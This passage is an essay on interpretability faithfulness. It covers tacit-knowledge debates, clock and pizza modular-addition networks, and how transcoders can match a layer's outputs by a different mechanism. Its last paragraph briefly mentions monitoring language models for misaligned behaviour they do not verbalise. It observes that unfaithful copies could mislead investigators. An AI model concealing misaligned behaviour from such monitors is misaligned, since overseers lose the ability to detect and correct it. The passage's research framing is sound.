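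Quine allowed that there could be an answer, but he wanted the claim to be tied to speakers' dispositions, meaning how they would behave in particular circumstances. These dispositions had to go beyond which sentences speakers accept. For example, speakers might be willing to rearrange a sentence in one way but not another. Chomsky had dismissed talk of dispositions to speak, because the probability that someone will utter any given sentence is close to zero. Quine replied that solubility would be equally useless if it meant the probability that a substance dissolves, whether or not it is in water. Similarly, two trained networks that behave alike in normal use may behave differently when someone removes a part.

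Chomsky's main reply, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), was that Quine asked more of linguistics than of other sciences. In physics, too, more than one theory always fits the evidence, but physicists do not conclude that there is no fact about which theory is true. Linguists can look for evidence in other constructions, in other languages, in how children learn to speak, and in experiments on how people hear sentences. If one grammar fits everything known about how children learn languages and its equivalent does not, that is a reason to think speakers use the first.

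King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that this reply succeeded, but disagrees with that consensus. King prefers the philosopher Michael Devitt's approach, which separates rules that describe the structure of sentences from rules that speakers use to process them. That distinction seems right, and it limits Chomsky's reply. Evidence that one grammar is simpler, or works better across many languages, may show that it describes English better without showing that anyone's brain carries out its steps. Evidence from learning and from experiments on individual speakers bears more directly on what the brain does.

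### A language with a hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Gareth Evans (1981) used a tiny language to work out what such evidence could look like. The language has ten names (a to j) and ten predicates (F to O). Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" means "is bald", the sentence joining them means that John is bald.

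One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so they are functionally equivalent. Evans proposed that someone tacitly knows the word-based theory if they have a separate disposition for each word, and a single underlying state explains how they understand all the sentences containing that word. The two theories then lead to different expectations:

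| | An axiom for each sentence | An axiom for each word and one for combining them |
|---|---|---|
| Learning: a teacher explains only the 19 sentences that contain "a" or "F" | The speaker understands 19 sentences | The speaker has met every word and can understand all 100 |
| Loss: an injury destroys one axiom | One sentence goes | Ten sentences go if the axiom was for a word, and all 100 if it was for combining |
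| Revision: the speaker finds out from one sentence that "a" refers to someone else | The other nine sentences with "a" keep their old meaning until the speaker relearns them | All ten sentences change together |

Wright (1986) says that a satisfactory theory must reflect the presumed causal structure of the physical states behind the speaker's dispositions. A theory can therefore give the correct meanings for all 100 sentences and still be unsatisfactory.

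None of these patterns is conclusive. A speaker who had memorised 100 separate sentences might store the ten about John close together in the brain, so that one injury destroyed them all. A speaker who normally worked word by word might also have memorised a few common sentences, which could survive the loss of a word. But an explanation that needed a separate coincidence to account for each of learning, loss and revision would soon become implausible. This is a stronger position than the one Quine described, because the rival theories now predict different observations.

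In 1987 Martin Davies refined the account, and Heal (1994) considered the result the best available. Davies required the causes of a speaker's understanding to mirror the theory's derivations. If one axiom is used to derive the meanings of several sentences, the same state in the speaker must help explain how they understand all of them. This allows finer distinctions, such as between a 21-axiom theory with a separate rule for combining words and a 20-axiom theory that builds the rule into each predicate. In the 20-axiom theory, the axiom for "F" would read "a name followed by F is true if the person named is bald". If a speaker used this theory, losing one axiom could never affect more than ten sentences, whereas losing the combining rule in the 21-axiom theory would affect all 100.

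Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar demand of computer models of the mind in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He called a model strongly equivalent to a person only if it reaches the same answers by the same algorithm, using the same basic operations. Response times can provide evidence of whether the algorithms match. Someone who adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes about ten times as long for 1,000 as for 100, while someone who uses the formula n(n+1)/2 hardly slows down.

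### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can measure and remove parts of a trained network much more freely than parts of a speaker's brain. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas did this with networks that had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. They used a clock with 59 numbers, which gives 3,481 possible pairs to add.

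Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers, the type of network used in language models. One learned how much weight, or attention, to give each part of its input, as transformers normally do, while the other gave the two numbers being added a fixed, equal weight. Both learned to add perfectly and represented the numbers as points on circles, but the researchers concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

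The network with learned attention used the clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To add the angles using coordinates, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other.

The network with fixed attention used the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 7 and 9, whose sum is also 4 on this clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, and every other answer has its own line. The network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, much like identifying a pair of opposite pizza slices.

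Both algorithms give each possible answer a score and choose the answer with the highest. If a and b are the two numbers, c is a possible answer, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores from one circle are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, the correct answer always scores 1 under the clock algorithm. Under the pizza algorithm, it scores 0.87 when adding 1 and 3, 0.5 when adding 12 and 4, and 0 when adding 5 and 11. Since 5 and 11 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. A clock with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a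 pair nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the networks apart:

| Test | Fixed attention (pizza) | Learned attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the network's representation of the first number affects the scores in the same way as a small change to its representation of the second. The effects are the same in an average, where raising either 3 or 5 by one raises the result by a half. They usually differ in a product, because raising the 3 by one adds 5 to the result and raising the 5 by one adds only 3. A symmetricity near 100% therefore counts against the clock algorithm, which needs multiplication.

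Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means the score depends heavily on distance, as the pizza formula predicts.

The accuracy test is an ablation and comes closest to Evans's test of loss. Zhong and colleagues removed all but a few circles from the networks' representations of the numbers. With only one circle left, the pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs and always wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. They also compared both formulas with the pizza network's scores for each of its three main circles. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%.

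These results are good evidence that the two networks worked differently, because several tests agree and the formulas predicted how the networks would fail. If someone offered the clock network as an explanation of the pizza network, its fidelity would be 100% over all 3,481 inputs. But distance irrelevance is calculated only from the scores a network outputs. The two networks are functionally equivalent if the output is the chosen answer, but not if it is the full set of 59 scores. An auditor with access to the scores can therefore rule out some surrogates that match every answer.

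The networks probably learned more than two algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the share of learned attention, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, though some may have combined the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task met the researchers' criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work.

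### One abstract algorithm

Two papers from 2025, by largely the same team, dispute the conclusion that the networks use different algorithms. In the earlier one, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clock and pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

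According to this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first narrows the possibilities to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This does not work directly for 59, which is prime. But each circle in a network can narrow down the answer approximately, by favouring a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. Because different circles favour different groups, only the correct answer gets strong support from all of them.

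McCracken and colleagues support this with evidence from many networks. In every type of network they tested, the units in the first layer responded to the two inputs in simple wave patterns. When they replaced units with fitted waves, accuracy usually stayed the same. The number of different waves grew roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size, as their theory predicted. On a clock with 66 numbers, networks tended to use waves that matched the factors of 66.

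This account is compatible with the earlier findings. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that very different clock and pizza circuits can carry out the individual steps. To explain why researchers had disagreed, they refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how the procedure is physically carried out. They place their algorithm on the first level. It does not fit there well, because it specifies more than the problem the networks solve, which is adding numbers on a clock. But it leaves out too much about how each circle's score arises to be a full account of the procedure, so Marr's three levels may not be enough here.

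In the later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks with fixed and learned attention use the same algorithm even at the level where Zhong and colleagues found a difference. They grouped the first-layer units that share a circle and studied the totals these units receive before applying ReLU. If each unit treats the two inputs alike, the group's totals form a flat disc, which contains the same information as the pizza algorithm's midpoint. If the units treat them independently, the totals form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two numbers separate.

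Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and both formed a disc. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the patterns for fixed and learned attention were also nearly the same. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

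The paper makes a strong case that the two types of network have similar first layers, but a weaker one that their algorithms are the same. When the team repeated the 2023 tests, the results for the two types overlapped, so neither test can reliably classify every network. Yet the two types still differed in average gradient symmetricity, and the paper rates this difference as very strong in one of its tables. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that the two types are "very close to each other under all metrics". The paper also reports that a few units in networks with learned attention respond to the sum of the two numbers, as a clock circuit would. If the 2023 clock network was really using midpoints, someone still has to explain why its accuracy did not depend on distance when it had only one circle left.

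McCracken and colleagues' first paper is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' account because it describes the networks more abstractly. The second paper contradicts that account, and further experiments could settle which is right.

### When two algorithms count as the same

A general definition of "the same algorithm" would help settle such disputes, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise definition can capture how people use the phrase. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others exactly. Given 48 and 18, the modern version divides 48 by 18 to get remainder 12, then 18 by 12 to get remainder 6, then 12 by 6 to get remainder 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, going from 48 and 18 to 30 and 18, then 12 and 18,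 then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6.

Most mathematicians call both the subtraction version and the division version Euclid's algorithm. But the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who has not learned division can use it. On a simple computer that divides by repeated subtraction, the two versions can become the same program. Whether they differ therefore depends on whether division counts as a single step. Pylyshyn's definition of strong equivalence allows for this, because it requires the same basic operations as well as the same algorithm.

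Another example resembles choosing between a decision tree and a look-up table as a surrogate. One procedure follows a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions, but any one case needs only six of them, because each answer determines the next question. A second procedure looks up the answers to all 63 questions and then finds the result in a huge table. Blass and colleagues describe a series of procedures between these two. Each looks up the first k answers together and then continues one question at a time. Increasing k by one seems like a minor bookkeeping change, but the procedures at the two ends look like different algorithms. If each neighbouring pair is "the same", it is hard to say where the difference arises.

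They also argue that sameness depends on purpose. A difference in memory use may matter to someone programming a phone but not to someone programming a large computer. A mathematician who wants to use the method in a proof may care only about the idea behind it. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2006) similarly calls it "really a subjective decision" whether two programs are essentially the same.

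If they are right, there may seem to be no fact about whether an explanation uses the same reasoning as a model. An auditor and an engineer could give opposite answers about the same surrogate because they wanted it for different purposes, and neither would be mistaken.

But people can still test an explanation without a general definition of "the same algorithm". They can say which steps the explanation is meant to share with a model, and whether the model carries out those steps is then a matter of fact. Whether an injured speaker loses one sentence or ten does not depend on why anyone wants to know. Blass and colleagues also doubt that a precise definition would work even for one person with one purpose. That person might call each neighbouring pair of versions between the tree and the table the same, but not the tree and the table themselves. This makes the boundary vague, but the procedure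 still consults six answers at one end and 63 at the other, however people classify the versions in between.

So the question still makes sense, but researchers have to state the level of detail at which an explanation is supposed to be accurate. If only the answers count, every functionally equivalent surrogate uses the same reasoning as the model, including a table of 108,864 answers. Only an exact copy does if every detail counts, and in that sense Rudin was right that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model. Useful explanations fall between the two. Researchers should choose the level before testing an explanation, because otherwise they could respond to any failed test by switching to a more abstract description.

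The tomato network calls medium and big red tomatoes ripe, but it doesn't use separate hidden units to handle the two sizes. NN2Rules describes each hidden unit exactly before producing its final list of rules. An engineer who kept those descriptions could see that both units make the same check, and would know what to expect after deleting one of them.

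## Transcoders that copy a layer's output by another mechanism

The networks in the clock experiments were small enough for researchers to study their units directly. This is much harder in language models. One layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 10,240 units, or neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a more readable copy of the model's layers and look for circuits in the copy. A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that researchers propose as the source of some behaviour. The copy has to reproduce the output of every layer it replaces, which is more demanding than reproducing only the final answer, but it can still do so by different steps.

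### How researchers build the copy

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes the information at each token. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. It is made up of features, which here means parts of the transcoder, not inputs such as age. Each feature activates when a particular pattern is present in the input, and then adds a fixed list of numbers to the output. A transcoder usually has far more features than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active on any one token. Training reduces both the error in the predicted output and a sparsity penalty on active features. The penalty is meant to make the transcoder easier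 to interpret, because a person can examine a few dozen active features one by one.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) traces transcoders to 2023 and credits *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) with the first rigorous evaluation. A sparse autoencoder, an older tool, describes only what a model represents at one point in its computation. A transcoder also describes how one set of values produces the next, so it can be wrong about the computation in a way that an autoencoder cannot.

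Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains their output connections to layer ℓ. An ordinary (per-layer) transcoder has only the connections W(ℓ→ℓ).

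Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions, while leaving attention unchanged, produces a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Fidelity is presumably higher on ordinary text.

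They read circuits from a corrected version of this copy. For each prompt they studied, they added corrections that cancelled the copy's errors, and they held the attention patterns at the original's values. These changes guarantee that the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence of a shared mechanism.

The corrected copy is useful because people can follow its computation. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so researchers can draw a graph of how earlier features led to later ones. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph ran from each of the last three words to features that promote that word's first letter, and from those features to the answer. Cross-layer transcoders also shorten the average path from input to answer, to 2.3 steps compared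 with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, several other groups have since built versions of the method.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the copy and making the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The differences grew over later layers. Larger copies matched the original's predictions more often, but they seemed slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects, and worse still at predicting their size. Choosing the copy with the highest fidelity could therefore favor a less faithful mechanism.

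### A feature that memorised one example

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed how a transcoder can go wrong even when it copies a single layer. The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.4, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second 0.4. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, its features were almost exactly these neurons.

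He then made 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated example, p, was 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now developed a feature that responded to p as a whole and produced p as its output. With round numbers chosen for illustration, such a feature would add this amount to each of the first three outputs:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

On p, the amount is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, which is correct in all three places. On a list where only x₁ is 1, the amount is 0. The target has no neuron that reads three numbers together, so the transcoder had memorised something the target had not.

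The sparsity penalty encourages memorising. The target's own method needs three active features on p, one for each 1, while memorising p needs only one. This saves two active features on 5% of the examples, or 0.1 per example on average. Repeating p more often increases the average saving, and a stronger penalty increases how much each saved feature reduces the loss. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and penalty strength controlled whether such features formed.

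Language models probably memorise some of their training text, so a faithful transcoder would need features that memorise text too. Finding such a feature is therefore not enough to tell whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

On p itself, the target and the memorising feature give the same output. They differ as soon as the input moves. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the target's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, while the feature's become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, showing how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. At p, the two tables for the first three places are:

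| | Target: x₁ | Target: x₂ | Target: x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | Transcoder: x₂ | Transcoder: x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. In this example the difference is 6, because six entries are off by 1, even though the output error is 0. Calculating the full Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of computation, so Olah instead compared how the two outputs would respond to a small push in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly mixed together.

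Jacobian matching has a loophole because a transcoder can contain barely active features with large weights. These features change the Jacobian but add almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. Olah reduced this problem by using a penalty that came closer to counting active features.

Matching the Jacobian exactly may not be desirable in a real model. Olah believes that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several shared neurons, which researchers call superposition. If one concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian will also contain weak responses from the other concepts that those neurons help to represent, and a copy that matched the Jacobian exactly would reproduce them. Olah asked readers to treat the note like preliminary thoughts shared at a lab meeting, and he tested the remedy only on toy problems.

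He also gave a reason for some confidence in transcoders. They replace a model one step at a time and have to produce the right values after each step, which limits how far their mechanism can diverge from the model's. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably have to be the same program. This reason is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a feature at the first layer can directly supply the output of later layers.

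### A two-step circuit copied in one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a target model whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The first layer has four neurons:

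- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

- i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 when the first pair differs, and g + h is 1 when the second pair differs. The total reaches 2, making i equal to 1, only when both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder kept the two steps, with second-layer features that read e, f, g and h. The cross-layer transcoder had no active second-layer features and instead used eight first-layer features as a look-up table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true and wrote the correct values for both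 layers. The other four detected pairs that did not differ and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

An ablation that stops the second layer from reading e, f, g and h shows the difference. In the target, i becomes ReLU(0 − 1), which is 0 for all inputs. The ablation has no effect on the copy, because the copy takes its final answer directly from features that read a, b, c and d.

| Inputs | Number of cases | e + f + g + h | Answer before the cut (both) | Target after the cut | Copy after the cut |
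|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cross-layer feature is not always a mistake. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and one feature that writes to all of them describes this more simply than a chain of near-duplicates. The ablation, which cuts the link between layers, can help to distinguish this case from one where a later layer turns the information into something new. The cut should break the behaviour only in the second case.

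Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible example in a language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder traced everything to features at layer 1. They said that if the original model contains this mutual reinforcement, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

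### Why one step costs less than two

The sparsity penalty used for cross-layer transcoders makes extra output connections cheap. For each active feature, the penalty is proportional to:

tanh(c × length × activation)

Here tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, c is a constant, and the length is measured after joining all the feature's output connections into a single vector. This joint length is the square root of the sum of the connections' squared lengths, so two connections of length 1 have a joint length of about 1.41, and ten have a joint length of only about 3.16.

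If c × activation is 1, a feature with one connection has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. Adding a second connection raises the penalty by 0.13, to tanh(1.41), or 0.89, whereas adding a separate feature at the later layer would raise it by another 0.76. Some transcoders limit only the number of active features, so the extra connection adds no penalty. No part of the training objective favors a copy that keeps the intermediate step.

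A larger look-up table does not increase the penalty, which applies only to active features, so the table can grow until the transcoder runs out of features. If the target checked ten pairs instead of two, it would still need only 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, but a look-up table would have to cover the 1,024 input combinations that make the answer true. Lange and colleagues accept that look-up tables may be infeasible for the more complicated computations in real models, which would make a transcoder more likely to follow the original steps.

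### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If the penalty encourages shortcuts, cross-layer transcoders should do more of their computation in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using matching methods. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers of active features across layers.

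They also compared existing transcoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the influence on the model's answer came from features in the first two layers, while with the per-layer transcoder, the influence built up steadily through the model. This comparison is less controlled because different groups made the two transcoders.

Neither result proves that the copies are unfaithful. A cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent a persistent feature once, where it first appears, so even a faithful one might have more active features in its early layers than in its later ones. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each output connection separately, so that the penalty for ten would be about ten times the penalty for one. A researcher who tried a similar change on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers.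 Either the penalty is not the main cause of the imbalance or this remedy is too weak.

The two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of the same prediction. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", part of a widely used software licence, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the cross-layer transcoder, the important features connect mainly to features at the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the licence. In the per-layer transcoder, general features for lists of present-tense verbs work together with features that promote "sell" and related words.

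When Lange and colleagues tested the verb features on other text, the features became active where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 prompts without them. Suppressing the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. The researchers found nothing equivalent in the cross-layer transcoder.

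This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B responds to the pattern these features describe. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally completes the licence, because suppressing a feature can disturb an output that did not depend on it. Nobody knows the true circuit in either GPT-2 small or Gemma 2 2B. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder may correctly describe how the model completes the licence, and that the intermediate steps in the per-layer transcoder may not be part of the model's computation.

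Researchers still use matching outputs to check circuits. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model predicted the same next token as a small language model 98.7% of the time. The study said this meant "ruling out" a poor copy as the reason one type of circuit was missing. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, found that the copy produced similar pictures, and concluded that the transcoders were faithful enough for circuit analysis.

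The Boolean copy agreed with its target on 100% of inputs even though it was missing the whole second step. High agreement therefore rules out an inaccurate copy, but not one that uses a different mechanism. Skipping the step this way requires cross-layer connections, whereas Olah's memorising feature can appear in any transcoder, so both studies would need interventions to support their conclusions.

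### Whether a different mechanism matters if the outputs are right

When Lange and colleagues first shared the Boolean case, one reader asked them to find inputs on which the copy and the target give different outputs. The two agree on all 16 combinations of +1 and −1, but the inputs could take other values. This reader cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions about the model's behavior on new kinds of input. Another reader thought a one-step copy could be made to match the target everywhere, and asked whether its different circuit would then matter.

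One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly but use different methods, like the two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. In the researcher's view, a transcoder is meant to teach people how the original model solved the task, and matching its outputs perfectly on every input would not achieve that.

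The first reader's standard is enough for someone who only wants to forecast a model's outputs. Olah's worry is also in large part about new inputs, because a different mechanism may generalise differently. But an engineer may want to delete a component to remove an unwanted behaviour, or monitor an internal signal to tell whether a model is working through a problem or recalling a memorised answer. The Boolean copy would mislead that engineer even if its outputs were always right, because it implies that the link between the layers is safe to cut.

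Much of the disagreement disappears if "predictions" include the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the copy and the original respond to the same perturbations. By that measure, the two multiplying models would count as different. The first reader could accept this standard without believing that mechanisms matter for their own sake.

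### Jacobian agreement in Gemma 3

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders: Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) measures how well transcoders match the Jacobians of real language models. It uses the cosine similarity between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers. The similarity is 0.58 for the illustrative tables from Olah's example, even though the outputs are identical. It was about 0.3 for a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

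A transcoder this sparse could not score 1. It had about 47 active features per token, so its output could respond to changes in at most about 47 independent directions, while the MLP it copies responds to changes in many more. For comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the same number of the MLP's original neurons, choosing the most active. In late layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came fairly close to the best score possible at that sparsity. The transcoder's 0.3 may therefore be more than half of what was achievable.

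Almost all of the agreement came from features that closely resembled a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if the pattern it detects and the output it writes both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to those of the same neuron. The neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, while the other features together scored about 0.05. Under a slightly looser definition, neuron features made up 9% of this transcoder's features but 64% of its activity.

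Many of the other features may depend on the random values that training starts from. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those values. In the largest pair, each with a million features, only about 22,000 features from one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. A different training method gave about 67,000 matches with a quarter as many features, and most of those matches were not neuron features. The researchers do not know what these non-neuron features represent, so it is too early to dismiss every feature that does not look like a neuron. Transcoder features were also much better than neurons at picking out particular two-word phrases.

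The Jacobian covers only very small changes. The main results do not include larger interventions, but one case study does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers identified 87 transcoder features associated with addition, of which 63 closely resembled neurons. Removing all 87 reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 reduced it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

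After Shabalin and Piotrowski had removed the other 63 features, removing the 24 as well lowered accuracy by another 45 points. They conclude that the 24 are probably artefacts of training, but if they removed the features at the same strength each time, this drop suggests otherwise. The 24 may carry information that the model needs only when the other 63 are missing.

Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. In two open-source examples, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be the least like neurons. The researchers take this as a hint that cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation. This interpretation fits the Boolean case, but they did not measure Jacobian agreement for these transcoders. A feature can also be unlike any single neuron without being wrong.

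Making transcoders larger may not help. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that Jacobian agreement seemed to get worse as transcoders for the 18-layer model grew. They give the example of addition, which transcoders represented with many separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", although other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically, as the clock networks did. Their alternative replaces an MLP with a set of larger operations, only a few of which are active at once. It matched the original Jacobian better, but they describe it as unfinished, and some of its operations were hard to interpret.

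### A language model with known parts

All these comparisons would be easier if researchers knew which features a transcoder should find. For this purpose, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model and trained it on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but allows only eight to be active at a time, so the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors. Most of the neurons are also fairly easy to interpret.

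Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one layer and gave it as many features as the layer had neurons, with the same limit of eight, so it could have copied every neuron. Its normalised squared error was 0.01, where 0 is a perfect match. But when they compared each neuron's output vector with the closest one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees.

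A rarely active neuron hardly affects the error but counts as much as any other in the average similarity, so some of the mismatch may involve neurons that seldom matter. A sparse autoencoder did considerably worse, at 0.465. Predicting a layer's output from its input seems to bring a copy closer to the real components, but a very small error does not show that the copy has found them.

### Tracing circuits without a copy

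Researchers can avoid the problem of an unfaithful copy by studying the original neurons. Rudin similarly advises using a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one, but studying the neurons works only if the original model turns out to be readable. Several groups argued in 2026 that it largely is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits directly through MLP neurons and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* criticises training a second model and studying that instead, and maintains that people can now understand most neurons.

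Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer one explanation for why neurons had seemed confusing. A neuron may activate for several unrelated reasons, but in about 99% or more of the cases they sampled, it did not contribute two unrelated concepts to the output at once. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that replacement models made from the most active neurons, with a small trained adjustment, predicted the original model's outputs better than transcoders did, although the same neurons were worse at reproducing the individual layer's output. A copy can therefore match a layer more closely by capturing details that have little effect on the model's final predictions.

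Decomposing whole models has become a less central aim at Anthropic, where much of the transcoder work began. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words and finding its causes. Such investigations often depend on what happened inside a model when it acted, so a transcoder that matched a layer's output by a different mechanism could point investigators to the wrong cause.

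## Several circuits that pass the same tests

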